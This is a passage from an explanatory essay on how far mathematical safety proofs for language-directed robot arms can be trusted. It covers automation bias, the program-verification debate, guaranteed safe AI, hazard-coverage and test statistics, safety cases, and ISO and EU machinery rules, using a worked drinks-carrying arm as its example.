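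People also monitor less when a machine monitors for them. *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared students doing simulated flight tasks with and without a computer aid that flagged important events. Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to flag, while students with only the gauges missed 3% of the same events. Students with the aid also followed its wrong recommendations about 65% of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it. The experimenters had told them that the gauges were always right but the aid could be wrong. A caveat alone may therefore do little to prevent over-reliance.

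Robots can inspire the same trust. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), Robinette, Li and colleagues filled a building with artificial smoke and set off an alarm. All 26 participants followed a guide robot, although half of them had just watched it navigate badly. The sample was small, and following a robot labelled as an emergency guide may have seemed the best option available.

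None of these studies involved a robot's safety filter or varied the wording of a guarantee. They make it plausible that someone would stand closer to an arm described as provably safe, but they don't show it. If people do stand closer, they can break the assumptions the proof depends on. For example, a filter may assume that hands approach at no more than half a metre per second because people were cautious when engineers took the measurements. Dalrymple and colleagues raise the same problem for self-driving cars, whose good test record may stop being a guide if other drivers get used to them and drive more aggressively around them. Assumptions about human behaviour were among the rarer ones in Li and colleagues' survey, with less than 6% of the labels.

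### The dispute over program proofs

Computer scientists had a similar argument in the 1980s. In *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith recalled a false alarm from October 1960, when an American early-warning system in Greenland reported a massive Soviet missile attack. Its radar had picked up the rising moon. A proof that the software met its specification would not have helped if the specification didn't mention the moon. Smith argued that such proofs compare two descriptions, a program and a specification, without showing how either relates to the world. He wanted his colleagues to say "relative consistency" instead of "correctness".

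James Fetzer went further in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). He argued that people can prove things about algorithms, which are abstract, but that a running program is a physical process whose behavior can be known only by observation. Ten computer scientists replied in a letter that called the article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous". They said nobody in the field made the claim Fetzer was attacking, because specialists knew that their proofs concerned models. Dobson and Randell (1989) saw some merit in Fetzer's complaint because, as the title of their response, *Program Verification: Public Image and Private Reality*, suggests, the field's public image differed from what specialists knew.

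Both sides had a point, and the same is true of the debate about robots. Hsu and colleagues are right that control theorists don't promise absolute safety, but an outsider who reads "mathematically proven strict safety guarantees" could reasonably think they do.

British defence researchers designed the Viper microprocessor for safety-critical uses, and its promoters advertised a mathematical proof of the design. But the completed proof went only part of the way from the specification to the circuit. According to Donald MacKenzie's *Mechanizing Proof* (2001), Charter Technologies, which sold Viper products, sued the Ministry of Defence in 1991 over how it had described the proof. Charter went out of business before a court could rule on what "proof" had meant.

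Later evidence shows where verified systems can fail. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) reviewed and tested three systems that let groups of computers work together. The developers of all three had machine-checked proofs, but the study found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results. Eleven were in the unverified code that connects the verified part to the operating system and the network, three were in the specifications, and two were in the verification tools. None were in the verified protocols.

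In a language-directed robot, the connecting code corresponds to the cameras, perception software and motor drivers, and the specification corresponds to the constraint set. The same pattern appeared in the robot experiments when someone looked for failures outside the proof, although three systems are a small sample and servers, unlike robots, don't have to recognise objects such as vases.

### Guaranteed safe AI

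One response to all this is to make the premises part of the guarantee. Dalrymple and colleagues, a group of 17 researchers that includes Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, propose this for AI in general under the name *guaranteed safe AI*. A system qualifies if it has three components:

- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings;
- a *safety specification*, which describes which effects are acceptable;
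- a *verifier*, which supplies a proof or a bound on the probability that the system breaks the specification, relative to the world model.

A safety filter already has a simple world model, specification and verifier. Its world model is the dynamics model plus the map of obstacles, its specification is the constraint set, and the invariance proof serves as the verifier. But the proposal requires a world model that includes every future effect that matters to the specification. If the specification is "start no fires", a filter that models only joint angles doesn't qualify, because its model leaves out temperature. The specification should also encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally after collective deliberation, so engineers would not choose it alone.

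Dalrymple and colleagues don't require perfect models. In a simple example, a proof covers n steps, and the world model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step. The system then meets the specification with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

Suppose a robot arm receives 20 commands a second and ε is one in 10,000. Over a 15-second movement (300 steps), the lower bound on the probability of staying safe is about 97%. Over an hour (72,000 steps), it is below 0.1%. The arm would probably do far better, but a bound that low isn't useful, and someone would still have to justify the value of ε.

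Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a household robot. Its specification asks it to carry out diverse tasks while "ensuring no harm comes to humans", and its world model covers the variety of homes and the robot's constraints. This specification only outlines a goal in ordinary English, and most of the work lies in defining "harm" mathematically. Dalrymple and colleagues admit that harm is a vague concept with disputed borderline cases. They rank specifications from level 0, where there is none, to level 7, where the specification completely encodes everything people might want in every context. A handwritten rule about distances to a vase is at level 3.

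Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that such a programme can't deliver strong guarantees about the physical world. He expects at best guarantees about rough approximations over short periods, and he thinks the most worrying threats are too complex to model. His argument applies Smith's objection to a much larger system. Dalrymple and colleagues concede part of it in a footnote, where they write that even a perfect model of physics would not be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because the answer also depends on facts about human cells.

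Proponents of provable safety answer the charge that the world is too complex to model by proposing, among other replies, to include uncertainty in the model. They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated dangerous plans reliably must itself be able to predict the world, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This may be a good reply when the worry is a scheming superintelligence, but it doesn't help much with household robots, because a robot can ruin a laptop by spilling water on it without being able to predict anything about water.

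Their more general reply is that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model "simply makes these assumptions explicit". That is true, but different approaches depend on different assumptions. Engineers who test a robot in 1,000 real kitchens assume that the next kitchen will resemble those, but they don't need to know how water sloshes. A proof about a model doesn't require the kitchens to be alike, but the model has to get the sloshing right. Explicit assumptions are easier to criticise and check, which is a good reason to prefer them, but they may still be false.

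### What a conditional proof is good for

Engineers often rely on conditional results. A structural calculation shows that a bridge will stand if the steel has the stated strength, the ground holds and the lorries are no heavier than expected. Dalrymple and colleagues cite estimates that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, compared with fewer than 0.4% per decade after civil engineers had a deeper theory. Better materials and inspections presumably helped too. The calculations are useful even though a flood can still wash away the foundations.

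Proofs can also remove a whole class of failures. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Xuejun Yang, Yang Chen and colleagues (2011) used randomly generated programs to test compilers, which translate code into a form computers can run. They reported more than 325 bugs in various compilers. In CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof, they found some early errors in the unverified parts but no wrong translations in the verified part after about six years of processor time. Similarly, if a safety filter's premises hold, no hallucination by the language planner or malicious instruction can drive the arm into the vase.

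A paper can also claim safety without overstating it. The dissertation *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) lists the assumptions its methods share, including accurate dynamics and good enough perception, and gives a case that breaks one of them, in which a previously hidden obstacle appears right next to the robot. It also separates its experimental evidence from a formal certificate for the whole control loop, which would need a further verification step.

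Finally, engineers can use a proof to decide where to look after a failure, because at least one of its premises must have been false. Hu and colleagues used their theorem this way when they traced AEGIS's remaining collisions mainly to perception. But the theorem's list of assumptions covers only part of the problem. It omits the object in the gripper, which made a large difference in Wilkinson and colleagues' tests.

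## How should a guarantee be stated and checked?

Filling in a standard form might have revealed this omission in AEGIS. The form needs eight entries: the property the proof establishes, the certified set, the dynamics model and its disturbance bound, the perception error bound and the evidence for it, who wrote the constraints, the hazards left out, the fallback, and the monitor that reports a broken premise.

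Suppose a household arm carries drinks past the vase from the earlier examples. Its makers could fill in the form like this:

| Part | Entry for the drinks arm |
|---|---|
| Property | The gripper and the mug in it stay at least 0.10 m from the vase. |
| Certified set | All positions at least 0.10 m from the vase, if the arm starts at rest. |
| Dynamics model and disturbance bound | The arm moves at the commanded speed with an error of at most 0.05 m/s, including any lag. It never exceeds 1 m/s and can brake at 2 m/s². |
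| Perception error bound and evidence | The software overestimates the distance by at most 0.04 m. Based on 99 recorded errands, this should hold in at least 90% of similar errands. |
| Author of the constraints | An engineer wrote the rule about the vase. No language model can change it. |
| Hazards left out | Spilling a drink on a laptop, handing a hot drink to a child, hitting the vase with the elbow, hitting people or other objects. |
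| Fallback | Brake at up to 2 m/s² and hold position. This can spill a full mug. |
| Monitor | Stops the arm and alerts the owner if the speed error exceeds 0.05 m/s, if two cameras disagree about the distance by more than 0.08 m, or if the filter finds no permitted command in time. |

These numbers determine the filter's rule. Let ĥ be the measured distance minus 0.10 m. Subtracting both allowances from the original limit gives

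v ≤ 2(ĥ − 0.04) − 0.05

The arm's real approach speed is then at most 2(ĥ − 0.04), which is never more than 2h, so the original proof applies. The arm stops when the measured distance is 16.5 cm, so a buyer can tell that it won't fetch a mug right next to the vase.

The perception entry limits the whole guarantee. The 4 cm error bound comes from conformal prediction, with each recorded errand scored by its largest overestimate. The error may exceed 4 cm in up to one errand in ten, and the theorem doesn't apply to those errands.

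The monitor can't detect every broken premise. If each camera is off by at most 4 cm in either direction, the two readings differ by at most 8 cm, so a larger gap proves that at least one camera has exceeded its bound. But if both cameras miss the vase, their readings match and comparing them doesn't reveal the error. Sensor readings also can't show that 10 cm was the wrong margin or that someone forgot to write a rule about the laptop.

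The fallback can itself cause one of the uncovered hazards. If the arm brakes hard to protect the vase while holding a full mug above the laptop, the drink can spill and ruin the laptop.

A shorter version would fit in an abstract: "The filter keeps the gripper and a held mug 10 cm from a stationary vase in at least 90% of errands like the recorded ones, provided the arm's speed error stays below 0.05 m/s. It does not prevent spills." This is less impressive than "provably safe", but someone choosing a robot for a care home could use it to decide.

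A list of exclusions can also protect the maker more than the owner, since listing spills as an exclusion doesn't prevent one from damaging the laptop. The makers should therefore show what else, if anything, deals with each excluded hazard.

### Measuring hazard coverage

To measure hazard coverage (the share of identified hazards that a constraint represents), the makers first need a list of hazards from people who haven't seen the constraints. If the engineers who wrote the constraints also write the list, they will probably leave the same hazards out of both, and coverage will come out close to 100%.

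The people writing the list can start from accident records, such as the hospital reports behind the ASIMOV benchmark, and from standards. The 2024 draft of ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* has an annex that lists significant hazards for such robots. Sinha and colleagues offer a broader classification, which includes hazards that depend on context, behaviour that violates people's values although the user meant well, and deliberate misuse or attacks. Whoever writes the list should also watch people carry drinks at home, since a laptop on the kitchen counter is easy to overlook in a laboratory.

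The makers then map each hazard to a constraint. They can check the mapping simply by describing a scene in which the harm happens and calculating h throughout. In the laptop scene h never changes, so the distance rule doesn't represent the spill. If no constraint represents a hazard, the makers look for another safeguard, such as a lid on the mug. That safeguard needs its own evidence, because the owner may leave the lid off.

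Suppose the list has 46 hazards, of which constraints represent 14 and other safeguards address 23. Constraint coverage is then 30%, and nine hazards remain unaddressed. The makers should report those nine by name, because a chipped cup and a scalded child count equally in the percentage. Sinha and colleagues likewise call for safety metrics that separate failures by severity.

Two independent groups can also estimate how many hazards they both missed. Suppose one group lists 40 hazards, the other lists 30, and 24 appear on both lists. The second group found 24 of the first group's 40, or 60%. If its 30 hazards are also about 60% of all hazards, the total is about 50. The merged list has 40 + 30 − 24 = 46, so about four are missing.

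The estimate assumes that the groups find hazards independently and all hazards are equally easy to find. In practice, both groups will list the hot drink but may miss the guest's medication dissolved in a glass of juice. Obvious hazards increase the overlap between their lists, so the estimate of four is probably too low.

Nobody can know that a hazard list is complete. A month without a new entry shows that people are finding new hazards slowly, and the remaining ones may be hard to imagine. The problem is worse for a robot that follows language, because its owner can create a hazard with a new instruction or a new object. The makers can restrict the list to a stated use, such as carrying cold drinks between a counter and a table, and add to it after every incident. But if the owner asks the robot to water the plants above the television, the list no longer covers the task.

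### What testing adds

Testing the complete robot can reveal an unlisted hazard or an unstated premise. If water lands on the laptop during a trial, the testers see it even if no constraint forbids it.

Suppose the arm completes 40 independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of that result is (1 − p)⁴⁰. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

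(1 − p)⁴⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/40) ≈ 0.072

So the bound is about 7.2%. If the true rate were higher than that, fewer than one in twenty such series would have no failures. Dividing three by the number of trials approximates the bound, giving 7.5% here. A single failure would raise the exact bound to about 11%.

The makers need 299 trials without a failure to bring the bound down to 1%, and 2,995 to bring it down to 0.1%. Testing alone can't establish very low rates. Hobbs and colleagues mention that commercial aviation's threshold for an "extremely improbable" event is one in a billion flight hours. By the same calculation, showing that failures are this rare would take about three billion flight hours without one.

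The calculation requires independent trials. Brunke and colleagues' 40 trajectories without a violation covered only eight pairs of a scene and a held object, with five trajectories per pair. If the trajectories for a pair tend to succeed or fail together, the evidence is closer to eight trials than 40, and eight trials give a bound of 31%. To make the trials independent, the testers would have to choose the kitchen, objects, lighting and instruction afresh each time.

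The testers must also draw the trials at random from the situations in which people will use the robot. Forty trials with an empty mug provide little evidence about full ones. If the testers fix a fault after trial 25, they cannot count the first 25 trials towards the total, because those trials tested a different version of the robot. They should define failure by what happens in the room, such as a moved vase or a wet laptop, instead of by the filter's own h.

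The proof about the filter still holds if the language planner changes, but the test results may not. A new planner may choose routes over the laptop that the old one avoided, so the spill rate could be much higher than 7.2% even with the same filter.

Sinha and colleagues point out that testing safety in the real world is unsafe by definition, as well as slow and costly. They therefore expect much of the evidence to come from question-and-answer benchmarks, simulations and learned models of the world, combined statistically with a limited number of real trials. A simulator can easily run 2,995 trials, but if it leaves out sloshing, those trials provide no evidence about spills. Sinha and colleagues emphasise the difficulty of making such tests trustworthy enough to support a safety claim.

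### Breaking one premise at a time

Random trials rarely break a particular premise, so testers should also break each one on purpose. Before each test they write down what the theory predicts and whether the monitor should react. For the drinks arm, with a foam vase, the tests could include:

| Premise | Change | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| The dynamics model is right | Add 30% to the moving mass | The arm keeps its margin, because the weaker brakes are still strong enough at the speeds the rule permits |
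| The state estimate is right | Hide the vase from both cameras | The arm may hit the vase, with no alarm |
| The robot starts safely | Start with the mug 8 cm from the vase | The arm backs away at 17 cm/s or more |
| The fallback is safe | Trigger a stop with a full mug above a tray | The arm stops in time and spills water |
| The computation finishes in time | Freeze the filter's computer while the arm moves | The monitor stops the arm |

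A wrong prediction is informative even if nothing breaks. If the heavier arm stops 9 cm from the vase instead of at the predicted distance, something is wrong with the model or the brakes, and the makers have found the problem before a customer does.

A test that breaks only one premise can be misleading, because unused allowance for another error may make up for the violation. Suppose the testers make the software overestimate the distance by 6 cm instead of the permitted 4 cm. If the motors have no drift, the arm stops 10.5 cm from the vase and passes the test. With the full permitted drift of 0.05 m/s towards the vase, it gets as close as 8 cm. The testers should therefore hold the other errors at their stated limits when they break a premise.

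Some premises also tend to fail together. A spilled drink makes the mug slippery and changes how its surface reflects light, so the grip and the distance estimate may both get worse. The testers can add such combinations once they know how the arm responds to each fault alone.

These tests measure what happens when a premise fails, not how often it fails. A robot that fails half of the tests isn't necessarily unsafe in half of all homes, so the results don't belong in the calculation with 40 trials. To learn how often a premise fails, the makers need records from ordinary use. If the monitor reports a speed error in one errand out of 200, they know how often that premise fails, at least in the cases the monitor can detect.

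### Where the theorem fits in a safety case

A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers write them for aircraft, railways and nuclear plants. The argument starts from a main claim, for example that the arm is safe enough to carry cold drinks in a home without small children. Engineers then divide that claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each of them directly.

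The claim about the drinks arm might divide into claims about collisions, spills, electrical faults and misuse. The filter theorem belongs under the claim about collisions. It replaces the claim "the gripper won't hit the vase" with several others, including that the model and the estimate are right. Each of these still needs evidence, such as a record of speed errors or the 99 errands. The theorem is valuable because it establishes which evidence is sufficient, and an assessor can check that step just once.

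The theorem does not support the branch on spills. The evidence for that branch might be that the arm refuses mugs without a lid, and a test of how well it recognises lids. If the branch is weak, the main claim is weak too, however strong the proof about the vase is.

Hobbs and colleagues define assurance as justified confidence, based on evidence from development, that a system works as intended. They say a safety filter should increase this confidence but doesn't remove the need for some confidence in the controller it supervises. Confidence in the controller matters especially for semantic hazards, where a sensible planner may be the only thing keeping the mug away from the laptop. Sinha and colleagues conclude that a safety case for a robot with very general abilities must rely heavily on evaluation, which they want to continue after release, as it does for self-driving cars.

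Safety cases can fail too. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the dangers that led to the fire, and that the people who prepared it had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway. An author who wants a particular conclusion can find evidence for it. A reviewer should therefore start with the hazards the safety case leaves out and the tests that went badly.

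### What the robot standards ask for

The best-known robot standard is ISO 10218, revised in February 2025. Its first part, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* (2025), covers industrial robots, and the second covers integrating them into workplaces. The new edition adds requirements on cybersecurity, clarifies those on functional safety (how dependably the protective functions work), and incorporates earlier guidance on robots that share a space with people. Several of its functions resemble a geometric filter. For example, speed and separation monitoring ties a robot's speed to its distance from people.

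The standard covers workplaces where the public is excluded and the operators are working adults. ISO excludes service robots and household products, so the standard doesn't apply to the drinks arm. Its section headings don't mention artificial intelligence, language or the meaning of objects.

The 2025 edition no longer uses the term "collaborative robot", because only an application can be developed and validated as collaborative. The same arm may be harmless when holding a sponge but dangerous when holding a knife. By the same reasoning, engineers could name the application they analysed instead of calling a robot "provably safe".

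ISO 13482 is more relevant to the drinks arm, because it covers service robots in homes and businesses. The published edition dates from 2014, and a revision has been under way for years. National bodies voted on a draft between August and November 2024, and ISO registered the final draft for formal approval on 24 July 2025. In June 2026, ISO still listed it as in the approval phase.

Besides distances, the 2024 draft has clauses on autonomous decisions and actions, instability while carrying loads, and extreme temperatures. Most of its hazard clauses include a part on verification and validation. Its scope is "limited primarily to human safety", so it covers burns to a guest but mostly excludes damage to a laptop. It has no clause specifically on language-model planners, although a planner that decides to carry coffee over a child's head is clearly making an autonomous decision.

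Work on humanoids focuses on falling. ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, is a committee draft for robots that need active control to stay balanced, so cutting their power isn't a safe fallback. ZDNet Korea reported in February 2026 that the project had more than 120 experts from 17 countries and aimed to publish the standard around May 2028.

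That draft also covers only industrial sites. It excludes loads that can be dangerous by nature, such as molten metal or acids, and so omits the kind of semantic hazard that comes from what the robot is carrying. Another ISO project, *Robotics — Safety requirements*, is meant to cover requirements common to industrial and service robots, and was still a working draft in April 2026.

The closest match to the laptop problem is ISO 21448, a 2022 standard on the "safety of the intended functionality" of road vehicles. It covers hazards that arise although no part has failed. For example, a camera system may work as designed and still misclassify a white lorry as sky. The spill was a hazard of this kind, since the motors, cameras and filter all worked as designed. Under the standard, developers also consider foreseeable misuse and search for unknown hazardous scenarios as well as controlling the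 known ones. However, the standard applies to road vehicles, so a robot maker would be following its method voluntarily.

Yang and colleagues had another standard in mind for their plan monitor, IEC 61508, which covers the functional safety of electronic systems and which they call ISO 61508. They argue that logical formulas checked by an expert could in principle meet such a standard, but they leave meeting it outside the scope of their work. A monitor that met it would still protect the laptop only if someone had written a rule about laptops.

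### What European law asks for

ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or a customer requires them. The European Union's main law on machine safety is the Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023). It replaces a 2006 directive and becomes mandatory on 20 January 2027, according to the *Guide to the Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2023) by Pilz, a maker of safety equipment. Some household electrical appliances fall under other EU rules, so the makers of a household robot arm would first have to determine which law applies.

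The regulation has broader aims than the service-robot standard. A recital reproduced in EU Monitor's *Regulation 2023/1230* refers to the health and safety of persons and, "where appropriate, domestic animals and property". The laptop could therefore belong in the risk assessment.

The European Parliament's summary of the regulation lists six categories of products for which a third party must assess conformity. One is safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure a safety function, and another is machines with such systems built in.

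A filter that enforces an engineer's fixed rule with a quadratic program falls outside these categories, but one that keeps learning which images show danger probably falls within them. A filter whose rules come from GPT-4o is a less clear case, because the model helps to ensure safety but its weights don't change during use. The planner may also fall outside these categories if the makers assign every safety function to the filter. The filter, which has the proof, would then receive the closest legal scrutiny, although the planner decides whether the mug passes over the laptop.

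The rules on AI in machines changed in July 2026. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), by the law firm Cuatrecasas, reports that an amending regulation appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and took effect three days later. The law firm Cooley explains that most of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems no longer apply directly to machinery. The European Commission must instead add health and safety requirements to the Machinery Regulation. EUROGIP, a French occupational-risk organisation, gives the deadline as 2 August 2028.

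None of these standards and laws has a requirement specific to language-model planners. They address semantic hazards only through general duties, such as assessing risks and foreseeing misuse, so the makers of a drinks arm that goes on sale in 2027 would have to decide for themselves whether a spill over a laptop belongs in their risk assessment. The Commission could settle part of this by requiring makers to list the hazards that a safety function leaves out.
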